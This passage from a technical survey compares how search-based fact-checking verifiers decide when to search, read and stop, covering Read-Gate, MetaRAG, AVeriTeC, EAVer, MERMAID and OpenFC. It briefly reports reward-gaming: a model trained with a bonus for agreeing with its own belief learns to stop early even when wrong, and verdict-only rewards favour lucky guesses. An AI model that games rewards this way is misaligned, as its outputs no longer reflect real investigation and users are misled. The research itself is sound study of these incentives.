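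A model's confidence still adds some information. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient, partly from internal knowledge and partly by guessing between a few options. Refusing to answer whenever passages are insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Instead, they trained a simple formula to predict errors from the model's confidence and a label for whether the passages were sufficient. For the same share of questions answered, accuracy was up to about 10% higher than with confidence alone, although the label added nothing for one model on one dataset.

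A verifier has less reason to accept correct answers guessed from insufficient evidence. If its verdicts are supposed to be based on evidence, a correct guess is still a failure when the retrieved passages are insufficient, because nobody can check it against them.

### Answering before reading

Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied agents that search and then answer without reading what they found. Their agent had one tool that returned five short snippets and another that opened the full text of a passage. It answered questions that each need several facts, from HotpotQA and two similar sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Over 12,000 runs, they looked for three failures among the wrong answers:

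- The agent answered without opening any passage.
- Its answer appeared only in snippets, never in the text it had opened.
- The text it had opened mentioned fewer than 80% of the names in the question.

These failures were most common when GPT-5 mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. They occurred in 13% of all runs on HotpotQA, 22% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 57% on MuSiQue, and accounted for about 65%, 62% and 87% of the wrong answers. The method checks for these failures first, so some of the same runs may also have had other problems.

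Across all settings without a reading rule, the agent answered wrongly without opening anything in 980 runs. In 59% of these, its answer did not appear in anything the search had returned, so it was probably guessing. In 24%, the answer did appear in an unopened passage. Only 50 of the 980 runs count as under-search, because the agent never searched. In nearly all the rest, it searched but stopped too soon.

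The prompt already required the agent to open at least one passage, unless a snippet contained the exact answer. Roh and Han tried removing that exception. They also tried Read-Gate, a rule in the surrounding program that rejects any answer the agent gives before opening a passage and prompts it to open one.

| GPT-5 mini, 1,000 questions per set | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
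| Runs with nothing opened, original prompt | 21.8% | 26.4% | 65.5% |
| The same, stricter prompt | 12.4% | 20.7% | 48.1% |
| The same, Read-Gate | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy, original prompt | 79.6% | 64.4% | 34.2% |
| Accuracy, stricter prompt | 79.6% | 61.6% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy, Read-Gate | 82.8% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| Accuracy, medium reasoning without Read-Gate | 90.8% | 88.8% | 67.1% |

The program's rule worked much better than the instruction, as was also true of the restrictions on sources in earlier experiments. Forcing the agent to read raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points on the questions where it had previously opened nothing. The rule added between half a turn and two turns per question.

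But a higher reasoning setting helped far more than the rule against stopping too early. In tests on 100 questions per set, adding the rule at that setting left accuracy unchanged on HotpotQA and lowered it by seven points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and four on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of runs that hit the turn limit rose from 15% to 35%. All eight answers that became wrong with the rule came from runs that had reached the limit. The rule can therefore use up the turns of an agent that was already reading enough.

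More reasoning does not always make a model read more evidence, though. When Roh and Han let Gemini 2.5 Flash use hidden reasoning, it more often answered without opening a passage on all three question sets, by 6, 25 and 43 percentage points. It also gave 44 to 73 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions, in a few cases because its replies were cut short.

Roh and Han also tested whether having the text was enough, by inserting the top passage into the agent's input without waiting for the agent to request it. Accuracy barely changed on HotpotQA, fell by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose by 3.9 on MuSiQue. They suggest that choosing to read helps the agent use what it reads. However, the agent sometimes treated the inserted text as a message from a user, which confounds the comparison. In 21 of the 53 HotpotQA questions that only Read-Gate got right, the agent given inserted text replied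 with thanks or a question, such as whether to reconsider.

The rule would be easy to add to a verifier that opens pages, by having the program reject "supported" or "refuted" until the model has opened at least one source. The gains may not carry over, since a verifier can guess the right label from three or four without reading. The rule might help a verifier most by reducing false support, which this experiment didn't measure. It also wouldn't catch the Def Leppard error, because the agent could open the band's page and stop there. Of the 1,725 reading failures Roh and Han counted, 43% happened after the agent had opened something.

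### Comparing belief with action

MetaRAG tries to make a model stop when it believes it has enough, and search when it believes it doesn't. At each step of training, the program separately asks the model whether it can answer the question confidently, given everything found so far. It compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the reply:

*b* = *P*(yes) − *P*(no).

If *b* is positive, the model should answer, and if *b* is negative, it should search. Answering with a negative *b* counts as premature, and searching with a positive *b* counts as over-search. The reward for a run with a correct final answer is

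1 + 0.1 × (share of steps where belief and action agree),

and a run with a wrong answer gets nothing. If the answer is correct and two of three steps agree, the reward is about 1.07. Before each real action, the program also proposes "search" or "answer" at random, and the model has to check whether the proposal is appropriate.

Qi and colleagues compared MetaRAG with GiGPO, another training method, on seven sets of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy rose from 39.8% to 41.7%, and with a 7-billion-parameter model from 43.9% to 45.4%. Variants of the smaller model show what each part contributed:

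| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| Without the bonus for agreement | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| Without checking a proposed action | 40.4% | 1.38 |
| Bonus only for avoiding premature answers | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| Bonus even when the final answer is wrong | 39.6% | 1.12 |

The bonus for agreement cut the number of searches by a quarter but did not raise accuracy. Most of the improvement over GiGPO seems to come from training the model to check a proposed action, and this training also made it search more. When the model could earn the bonus with a wrong answer, it learned to stop early, because predicting that it has enough information and then stopping counts as agreement.

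Training had rewarded the model for agreeing with its own belief, so that belief is a poor measure of whether it stopped too soon. Qi and colleagues therefore had a different model, GLM-5.1, judge each answer using the question, the retrieved passages and the reasoning. GLM-5.1 counted an answer as premature only if the agent should clearly have searched again first, and not if it had misread sufficient evidence. The share of answers judged premature fell from 35.6% with GiGPO to 30.1% with MetaRAG. GLM-5.1 also saw the correct answers, which may have made it more likely to call a wrong answer premature, so part of the fall may only reflect MetaRAG's higher accuracy.

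A verifier should check whether the passages justify a verdict instead of using MetaRAG's test, because a model may be able to answer confidently from memory when the passages contain nothing useful. It would also need to treat abstention separately. A model that has searched thoroughly and correctly answers "not enough information" has a low belief when it stops, and MetaRAG would count this as stopping too early. Giving the bonus only for correct answers also offers less protection with verdicts, because they are easier to guess.

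### Why abstention is hard

In the second AVeriTeC shared task, a 2025 competition, verifiers rarely got the less common verdicts right. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) tested systems from seven teams on 1,000 new claims. Each system had to run on a single graphics processor in under a minute per claim. A correct verdict earned a point only if the system's evidence covered about half or more of the facts in the annotators' evidence.

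| Correct verdict | Share of claims | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Supported | 22.2% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

No system scored above 0.1 on either of the last two labels, and four of the seven scored zero on both. This is partly because the two labels cover only 59 claims, so a team that never uses them loses few points and avoids applying them to refuted claims by mistake. Some teams did drop them. The condition on evidence also makes it hard to score on "not enough evidence", because a system has to find the same inconclusive facts as the annotators.

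People's judgements of the systems' evidence suggest that scoring is only part of the problem. Members of the teams and two volunteers read samples of evidence from other systems and chose a verdict. Where they chose "not enough evidence", the system had answered "refuted" 41% of the time, "supported" 30% and "not enough evidence" 24%. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from a sample of 37, but they show that systems gave definite verdicts on evidence that readers found insufficient.

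A model can reach a definite verdict from one good set of passages, but to abstain correctly it has to notice that evidence is missing from passages that may discuss the claim at length. Retrieved text seems to make this harder. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is justified, since the passages often contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

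The EFC team's system shows how difficult it is to build a rule for abstention. It decided when to use the two rare labels by measuring how similar the retrieved text was to the claim. This made it the fastest of the competing systems, at seven seconds per claim, but it scored zero on both labels. Similarity measures relevance, so a passage about Def Leppard's line-up can be very similar to a claim about its guitarist's birthplace without saying where he was born.

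Another team, FZIGOT, had its system write new questions and search again whenever the verdict was "not enough evidence", up to a fixed number of rounds. It scored 0.07 on that label, the second-best result. This rule makes sense when the first search missed a page, but it can't prevent premature stopping, because a model that wrongly answers "supported" after the first round never triggers a second. A verifier should therefore check whether the evidence is sufficient when it reaches a definite verdict as well as when it abstains.

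### When another search helps

If models stop too soon, an obvious remedy is to make them always search more. Let *w* be the chance that the current verdict is wrong, *r* the chance that another search corrects a wrong verdict, and *d* the chance that the extra text spoils a right one. The search raises accuracy when

*w* × *r* > (1 − *w*) × *d*.

The benefit of another search can shrink and then reverse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after one search *w* is 0.4, *r* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.05. Another search then adds 0.12 − 0.03, or nine percentage points of accuracy. After several searches, *w* may be 0.2 and *r* only 0.05, because the easily found evidence has already turned up. If *d* is still 0.05, one more search lowers accuracy by three percentage points, before counting its cost.

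McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, measured this with six models, from LLaMA 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o4-mini, on about 500 questions from each of three sets. They limited the agent to one, two or three searches, or set no limit on searches. Once the agent had used its allowance, the program removed the search tool and made it answer. They conclude that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off. Averaging their scores over the six models gives a more mixed picture:

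| Searches allowed | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 56.1% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 71.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 75.1% | 28.5% |
| No limit | 76.6% | 74.9% | 34.4% |

Accuracy levels off after three searches on HotpotQA but rises by another 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 5.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The effect also differs between models. Removing the limit raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on TriviaQA from 71% to 86% and lowered Qwen 3 14B's on HotpotQA from 69% to 64%. Three searches is therefore a reasonable starting point for short factual questions in a fixed collection, but an operator should test other limits. A verifier that reaches its limit should also be allowed to abstain, which these agents were not encouraged to do.

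Improving each search can help more than adding another. On HotpotQA, replacing keyword search with hybrid search and reranking raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points under the same limit. For the Def Leppard claim, searching for Campbell's birthplace is far more likely to help than searching for the whole claim again.

*AutoSearch* (2026) made one model run a set number of searches regardless of need. One search was nearly enough for questions about a single fact. For questions that combine several facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. FIRE similarly found that forcing extra searches on mostly easy claims did not help.

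Harder tasks need many more searches. Liu and Zhu estimated how much accuracy their agents would keep under a stricter search limit by checking when each successful run first found a document containing the answer. A limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of that accuracy, and a limit of 40 would keep 97% to 99.8%. These are upper bounds, because an agent that has found the right document may still need more searches to recognise the answer.

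Counting searches in ordinary runs can't settle whether more searching helps. In *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the systems that searched more were more accurate, but they were specialised research agents that also differed from the other systems in other ways. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of difficult questions about Korea, most models searched more in the runs they got wrong, probably because harder questions take more searches and also produce more errors. A better test is to change the maximum number of searches and keep everything else the same. When *K-BrowseComp* raised the maximum from 10 to 20, one model lost one point of accuracy and another gained four.

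## Training a model to search, read and stop

Most of the stopping rules above are written into a prompt or the program around the model. A developer can also train the model itself on thousands of claims to decide when to search, what to open and when to give a verdict, though choosing what to reward is the hard part.

### What a verdict-only reward teaches

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each claim several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The simplest score is one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. A common method, GRPO, then compares the attempts on the same claim by subtracting their average score from each score and dividing the result by the scores' standard deviation.

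Suppose a model makes eight attempts at checking the true claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. In three, it finds all the passages and answers "supported". In two, it answers "supported" without searching, and in another two it guesses "refuted". In the last, it searches carefully but misses the sentence about Alder and answers "not enough information". Five of the eight attempts earn a point, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Every correct attempt gets 0.375/0.484, or about +0.77, whether the model investigated or guessed. The abstention after a careful search gets −1.29, the same as the wrong guesses.

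Training on these scores encourages guessing as much as investigating, and a guess is often correct when one label is common, as "refuted" is in AVeriTeC. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents trained only on final answers often fail to reason faithfully from their evidence, even when their answers are right.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses visual puzzles, such as finding an object under one of four cups, to show how the reward affects when a model stops looking. If the model has lifted two cups without finding the object, it is equally likely to be under either of the others. A verdict-only reward gives a full point for a lucky guess. The paper's reward instead gives about −7 for answering at this stage, even if the guess is right, and close to zero for lifting another cup.

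Models rewarded only for the final answer ended up less accurate on average than before training. On three benchmarks, the new reward raised the share of puzzles they answered with sufficient evidence from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12% and from 36% to 74%. The gain in accuracy came from stopping later, since the trained models reasoned no better from the same evidence. The method needs a simulator that can calculate which answers are still possible, and nobody can calculate that for a claim on the open web.

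Fact-checking researchers can use the evidence that annotators collected as a rougher substitute. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, trained a verifier called ProFact on AVeriTeC. ProFact writes questions about the claim, searches for answers and gives a verdict. One version earned a reward only for its verdict, while the other also earned up to a point for questions that resembled the annotators' and up to a point for answers that resembled theirs.

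| Model | Accuracy, verdict reward only | Accuracy, rewards at each stage | AVeriTeC score, verdict reward only | AVeriTeC score, rewards at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6% | 68.8% | 34.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 70.2% | 31.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 69.6% | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 70.3% | 35.4 | 46.4 |

The AVeriTeC score counts a verdict only if the evidence also resembles the annotators' evidence. It improved by 7 to 17 points, but this overstates the method's benefit, because the reward and the score use the same measure of word overlap. The gain in accuracy, 4 to 7 points, is a fairer measure. The models trained on verdicts alone were only 2 to 5 points better than a program that always answers "refuted", which would score 61% on these claims.

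*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward for a verdict depend on the evidence the model cites. A correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict earns 2 points if the model cites every passage the annotators used, 1 point if it cites more than half, and nothing otherwise. The model can earn up to one more point for citing the right passages and no others, and another for following the required format. If a claim needs three passages, a correct verdict that cites all three earns 4 points, one that cites only two of them earns about 2.7, and a correct guess without evidence earns 1. When the researchers removed the evidence condition from the verdict reward, the share of runs in which their Qwen model found all the evidence fell sharply after 60 training steps.

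The condition doesn't apply to the label "not enough information", because claims with that label often have no annotated evidence. A model that abstains without searching can therefore earn the full 2 points when that label is correct, which gives it some incentive to abstain too readily.

### EAVer

Two verifiers from September 2026, EAVer and OpenFC, do not depend on annotated passages. Both first train a small model on complete examples of good investigations, which a larger model helps produce.

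Zheng and colleagues designed EAVer to check a long answer as a whole, where SAFE and FIRE check each claim separately. It works as follows:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims and gives each one a subject and a confidence of high, medium or low.
2. It groups the claims by subject. Claims about Einstein's birthplace, nationality and Nobel Prize would form one group.
3. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. If even one claim is doubtful, it runs one search for the whole group and receives three passages.
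4. After a search, it writes a one-sentence note with the decisive names, dates and numbers, and then judges every claim in the group.

The notes stay in the model's input, so the model can use them for later claims without searching again. It may run at most eight searches per answer.

The main version uses Qwen3-8B. Before training, and without search, this model accepted 89% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 90% on another. Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write demonstrations, because correct labels alone would not show the model when to doubt a plausible claim or what to look up. This teacher model saw the claims and their labels in advance, but it had to run real searches and reach each verdict through evidence or common knowledge, without mentioning the labels. A program discarded any demonstration with a wrong verdict, a faulty format, too many searches or a hint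 that the teacher had seen the labels. This left 1,447 demonstrations, or *trajectories*, which contained 19,334 verdicts in total and averaged 2.24 searches each. Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce the teacher's steps, but not the search results.

The team tested EAVer on VeriFastScore, whose training data also supplied the demonstrations, and on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-annotated answers that it had not used in training. The VeriFastScore benchmark shares its name with an older verifier that searches for each sentence and then judges all the claims together. In this table, FSR is the false support rate:

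| Verifier | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore: macro-F1 | VeriFastScore: FSR | FaStFact-Bench: macro-F1 | FaStFact-Bench: FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0 | 49.5% | 89.2% | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 61.3% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore verifier | 15.6 | 70.6% | 38.3% | 65.0% | 36.3% |
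| EAVer, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 71.8% | 38.5% | 66.0% | 41.2% |
| EAVer, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 72.4% | 40.9% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| EAVer, Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 73.4% | 41.6% | 74.1% | 35.9% |

With Qwen3-8B, EAVer had the highest macro-F1 on both benchmarks and used about a fifth as many searches as the VeriFastScore verifier. But on the VeriFastScore benchmark, it labeled more than 40% of the unsupported claims as supported, slightly more than the VeriFastScore verifier did. An operator who mainly wants to avoid such errors could reasonably prefer the VeriFastScore verifier for text like that benchmark's, despite the extra searches.

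On FaStFact-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 without search beat every search pipeline except the Qwen3-8B version of EAVer. It beat EAVer's two other versions by about six points, so EAVer does not reliably make a small model better than a large one that relies on memory.

On FaStFact-Bench, FIRE running on GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1 without search, although it accepted fewer unsupported claims. The two scores are hard to compare because the benchmark scores a verdict only if the claim's wording is close enough to the annotators' version. FIRE's claims matched much less often, so the two systems were scored on partly different sets of claims.

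The most striking result is the fall in Qwen3-8B's false support rate on FaStFact-Bench, from about 90% to 36%, but it has at least two possible causes. The model was tested without a search tool before training and with one afterwards. Nearly 30% of the claims in the training demonstrations were also unsupported, which alone could have made the model less likely to label claims as supported. Testing the untrained model with the same search tool would help to separate these causes, but the published results don't include that comparison.

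### Groups, doubts and notes

Zheng and colleagues removed EAVer's main features one at a time and tested the Qwen3-8B version again on FaStFact-Bench:

| Version | Macro-F1 | False support rate | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.1% | 35.9% | 4.1 |
| Without grouping | 71.8% | 39.4% | 6.4 |
| Without the confidence rule | 72.2% | 36.1% | 7.7 |
| Without reusing notes | 72.4% | 40.3% | 5.7 |

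Without the confidence rule, EAVer ran nearly twice as many searches and did not reject unsupported claims any better. This agrees with FIRE's finding that extra searches on easy claims are mostly wasted. The notes seem to matter more than the rule for preventing false support. They also reduced repeated work. Without them, the share of links that turned up more than once in the same answer rose from 0.3% to 7.4%.

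EAVer's stated confidence is still a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. On the VeriFastScore benchmark, its final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims sound familiar and lead the model to write broad queries. For the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, a search may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can easily confuse the two dates. When a claim contains an obscure name, the model writes a narrower query and gets better results.

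The way the team made the demonstrations may contribute to the problem. The teacher used the correct labels to decide which claims to mark as doubtful, but the small model has to imitate those doubts without seeing the labels. It can learn from the demonstrations that exact dates and obscure names are risky, but not which particular dates the teacher knew to be wrong.

### Changing only the verdict

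Sometimes EAVer found the right evidence but gave the wrong verdict. For these cases Zheng and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They made each pair by copying a faulty run and correcting only its wrong verdicts. Texts from separate attempts would also have differed in their searches, notes and length, and the model might have learned to prefer shorter notes or more searches. The team also calculated the training signal only on the words "supported" and "unsupported".

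They made 794 such pairs. In 405, the model had accepted an unsupported claim, and in 389 it had rejected a supported one. Without the second kind, the model could have improved its score by rejecting every claim.

This extra training lowered the false support rate for all three models on the VeriFastScore benchmark without lowering macro-F1. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-7B, from 38.5% to 34.2%, which is below the VeriFastScore verifier's 38.3%. The results in the main table are from before this step. The method doesn't change the searches, so it can only correct misreadings of the evidence and can't help a model that stops before finding it.

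### Reusing evidence without training

A verifier can also reuse evidence without this kind of training. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that stores evidence after each check and looks it up when a later claim mentions the same people, places or things. One model call breaks the claim into subjects, relations and objects. The program uses the subjects and objects to search its memory, first by keyword and then by meaning. A second model receives the results and can search further, for up to five steps. Unlike EAVer's notes, which last only for one answer, MERMAID's memory carries over from claim to claim.

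With GPT-5-mini, the memory cut tool calls across five benchmarks from 1,840 to 948. The reduction was largest on BingCheck, where calls fell from 159 to 38, and smallest on SciFact, where they fell from 342 to 253. Macro-F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.06. The savings depend on how much the claims overlap, so a verifier would save fewer calls on unrelated claims.

The team also gave the memory from one GPT-5-mini run to weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B, which often got stuck repeating tool calls, improved from 0.54 to 0.65 on FactCheck-Bench with its tools switched off. But GPT-5-mini had collected the evidence in that memory while checking the same benchmark, so Llama was given research on the claims it had to judge. The result shows that a small model can use evidence a stronger one has found, but we can learn little from it about how well the memory would help with new claims.

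Small differences between systems on these benchmarks may not mean much, because many of the labels appear to be wrong. Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 GPT-5-mini verdicts that disagreed with the official labels and sided with the model in about half of them. They were judging their own system, but FIRE's error analysis also found many faulty labels. Persistent memory adds a risk that these tests do not measure, since a verifier that stores a false or outdated page may reuse it for every related claim.

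### OpenFC: correcting each step

OpenFC also trains Qwen3-8B, but for single claims on the open web. Wang and colleagues produced their demonstrations with two larger models. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a model built for long searches, proposed each step. From the second step onwards, GPT-5.1 reviewed the proposal and kept or changed it before the program carried it out. It checked whether the reasoning followed from the evidence, whether a query would settle an important part of the claim and whether a verdict was premature.

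When a reviewer corrects a step before the model takes it, the rest of the run continues from the corrected step. If the model proposes to answer "supported" before it has found Mira's birthplace, the reviewer can send it back to search, and the next result becomes part of the demonstration. A reviewer who saw only the finished run could reject it but couldn't show how it should have continued.

GPT-5.1 did not have access to the correct verdicts. The team then kept only the 4,361 runs that had a correct verdict and more than three tool calls. This filter would still keep a run with four aimless searches and a correct guess, though the step-by-step review should make such runs less common.

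Training on the corrected runs instead of Tongyi's uncorrected ones raised accuracy by 0.4 points on AVeriTeC, 5.9 on SciFact, 3.0 on the numerical claims of QuanTemp++ and 2.5 on ClaimPlus, a set of 160 recent claims. The model still made 9.9 tool calls per claim, but it ran more searches and opened fewer pages.

OpenFC's date filter applies to the pages the model opens as well as to its search results. OpenFC also blocks 29 fact-checking sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and any address containing a phrase such as "/fact-check". The model can therefore read ordinary reporting from AFP, a news agency, but not AFP's fact-checking site. The list cannot cover every fact-checker, but the date filter should exclude most of the fact-checks it misses, since a fact-check normally appears after the claim.

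### A reward for searching economically

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 7,483 examples, chosen from claims that the model had failed on at least once in three attempts. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each claim. A correct verdict earns 1 point, a correct format earns 0.05, and efficient searching earns up to 0.15.

To calculate the searching bonus, the program takes the correct attempts with more than three tool calls and finds the shortest, with *t*ₘᵢₙ calls. An attempt with three calls or fewer gets no bonus. For an attempt with *t* calls, where *t* is at least *t*ₘᵢₙ, the share of the bonus is

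2^(−⌊(*t* − *t*ₘᵢₙ)/2⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bonus therefore halves for every two calls beyond the shortest eligible run. Suppose the correct attempts at one claim used 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 calls. The run with three calls doesn't count, so *t*ₘᵢₙ is 5:

| Tool calls | Share of the bonus | Largest possible bonus | Total with a correct verdict and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
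| 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0.075 | 1.125 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 0.0375 | 1.0875 |
| 12 | 1/8 | 0.01875 | 1.06875 |

The minimum of four calls prevents the model from earning the bonus by ending its search early. If no correct attempt used more than three calls, no attempt gets a bonus, because it is unknown how much searching the claim needs.

A correct guess without any search still earns 1.05, so the reward reduces the problem of lucky guesses but does not remove it. GRPO can also magnify the small bonus. If all eight attempts are correct, and half of them earn 1.20 and half 1.05, the average is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.075, so the economical attempts score +1 and the others −1. Right and wrong verdicts would get the same scores if half of the attempts were right and there were no bonuses. Once the model reliably gets a claim right, it learns mainly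 from the number of calls.

Wang and colleagues also gave more weight to claims labelled "conflicting evidence" (1.2 times) and "not enough information" (1.5 times), because these are rare and hard. They excluded tool calls that failed because of a network fault or an unavailable page, so that the model would not learn to avoid sensible actions.

The effect of these additions was large:

| Training | AVeriTeC accuracy | AVeriTeC macro-F1 | ClaimPlus accuracy | ClaimPlus macro-F1 | Tool calls |
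|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected demonstrations only | 66.2% | 46.5% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 9.9 |
| With ordinary GRPO | 71.6% | 37.8% | 52.5% | 35.8% | 8.0 |
| GRPO with label weights | 74.0% | 41.4% | 58.8% | 40.9% | 6.4 |
| GRPO with the search bonus | 70.6% | 40.7% | 60.0% | 45.1% | 8.2 |
| Complete OpenFC | 75.4% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 9.1 |

Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on AVeriTeC but lowered macro-F1 by nearly nine points, as would happen if the model had learned to favour common labels. Both measures fell on ClaimPlus, which the model had not been trained on. This is the clearest evidence from a fact-checking system that rewarding a model for its verdicts can undo useful behaviour it had already learned, although the team trained each version only once and ClaimPlus is small.

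With the search bonus alone, the model opened only 0.6 pages per claim and relied almost entirely on snippets, perhaps because opening a page counts against the model as much as a search does. With both the bonus and the label weights, it opened 2.4 pages per claim.

Reinforcement learning also made the model repeat its search queries less often. On QuanTemp++, the share of exact repeats fell from 8.3% to 0.2%, and the share of near-identical queries fell from 11.2% to 3.3%. The search results became only slightly more varied. OpenFC's score for how much each round's evidence differs from earlier evidence rose from 13.7% to 14.7%.

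### Six benchmarks

The next table gives accuracy on all six benchmarks. OpenFC was trained on claims from the first three, separate from those used for testing, and had no training on the others. GPT-5.4 used its built-in search.

| | Qwen3-8B with search | OpenFC, demonstrations only | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 without search | GPT-5.4 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 57.8% | 66.2% | 75.4% | 53.4% | 77.0% |
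| SciFact | 68.6% | 69.2% | 89.9% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| QuanTemp++ | 49.9% | 64.5% | 86.9% | 44.1% | 65.2% |
| ClaimPlus | 55.0% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 51.3% | 66.9% |
| Climate-FEVER | 42.3% | 43.7% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| HealthFC | 30.0% | 40.4% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 55.9% |
| Average accuracy | 50.6% | 57.7% | 70.4% | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| Average macro-F1 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 63.3% | 46.8% | 54.3% |

OpenFC, a model with 8 billion parameters, has the best averages in the comparison. But its lead over GPT-5.4 with search comes almost entirely from the first three benchmarks, which it trained on. It averages 84% on those against GPT-5.4's 74%, and 57% against 56% on the last three.

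The model probably also learned how each benchmark uses its labels. On QuanTemp++, it recognised 68% of the claims labelled "conflicting evidence", up from 24% before reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 with search recognised 9%. A model can learn what the annotators meant by "conflicting" from hundreds of these claims, but without them it must rely on the general definition.

OpenFC used an average of 9.1 tool calls per claim. MiroThink, a general search agent with 30 billion parameters, used 17.5 in the same environment and was ten points less accurate on average. Qwen3-8B used only 2.3 before training, so training taught it to search more.

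OpenFC is still weak at abstaining, even though abstention was given extra weight in training. It recognised 11% of the "not enough information" claims on AVeriTeC, 6% on Climate-FEVER and 40% on HealthFC.

### When search helps a strong model

Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nearly 24 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by almost six on HealthFC, although both benchmarks contain real claims.

On AVeriTeC, search mainly helped GPT-5.4 recognise false claims. It identified 50% of the refuted claims without search and 90% with it. Many of these claims are about specific events, posts or statements, and a model may have no reason to doubt them until it finds a report of what happened.

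Some of the gain may also come from leakage, since AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks and GPT-5.4 may sometimes have found the original verdict. OpenFC's date filter and blocked sites applied to the systems that shared its search tools, but the paper does not state that they applied to GPT-5.4's built-in search. On ClaimPlus, whose claims also come from published fact-checks, GPT-5.4 with search labeled all the supported claims, and no others, as supported, though it got a third of all verdicts wrong. This uneven result makes leakage more plausible but does not prove it.

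HealthFC works differently. Medical experts wrote its verdicts using systematic reviews and clinical trials, and labelled 423 of the 750 claims "not enough information". GPT-5.4's correct verdicts changed as follows:

| HealthFC label | Claims | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 202 | 170 | 162 |
| Refuted | 125 | 37 | 62 |
| Not enough information | 423 | 254 | 195 |

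Search improved the model's results on refuted claims but led to 59 fewer correct abstentions. Macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, was almost the same without search (55.9%) and with it (55.8%). The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often abstaining is the correct answer in this benchmark.

How the labels are defined could explain much of the change. Suppose the claim is that a herbal remedy prevents colds, and the only trials are small and poor. An expert applying clinical research standards would answer "not enough information". A health website might say the remedy doesn't work, and a model that reads it could reasonably answer "refuted". A model that finds trials with conflicting results might answer "conflicting evidence", but HealthFC has no such label, so the answer would count as wrong.

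The model may also have relied too heavily on weak pages. In the experiments on sufficiency, passages on the right subject made models less likely to abstain, and there are many such pages about health claims. Both explanations could be true, and the published totals can't separate them. A researcher would have to read the 59 lost abstentions and check whether the pages justified a firmer verdict.

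GPT-5.4's accuracy on HealthFC fell with search, but the published precision and recall imply that its false support rate fell too, from about 32% to 27%. Search was therefore still useful for an operator who mainly wants to avoid letting false health claims through.

Climate-FEVER's labels have the same weakness as SciFact's "NoInfo" label, because they rest on only five pieces of evidence from Wikipedia for each claim. Search reduced the share of "not enough information" claims that GPT-5.4 recognised from 19% to 6%. On SciFact, where the team had removed such claims, search did not change accuracy.

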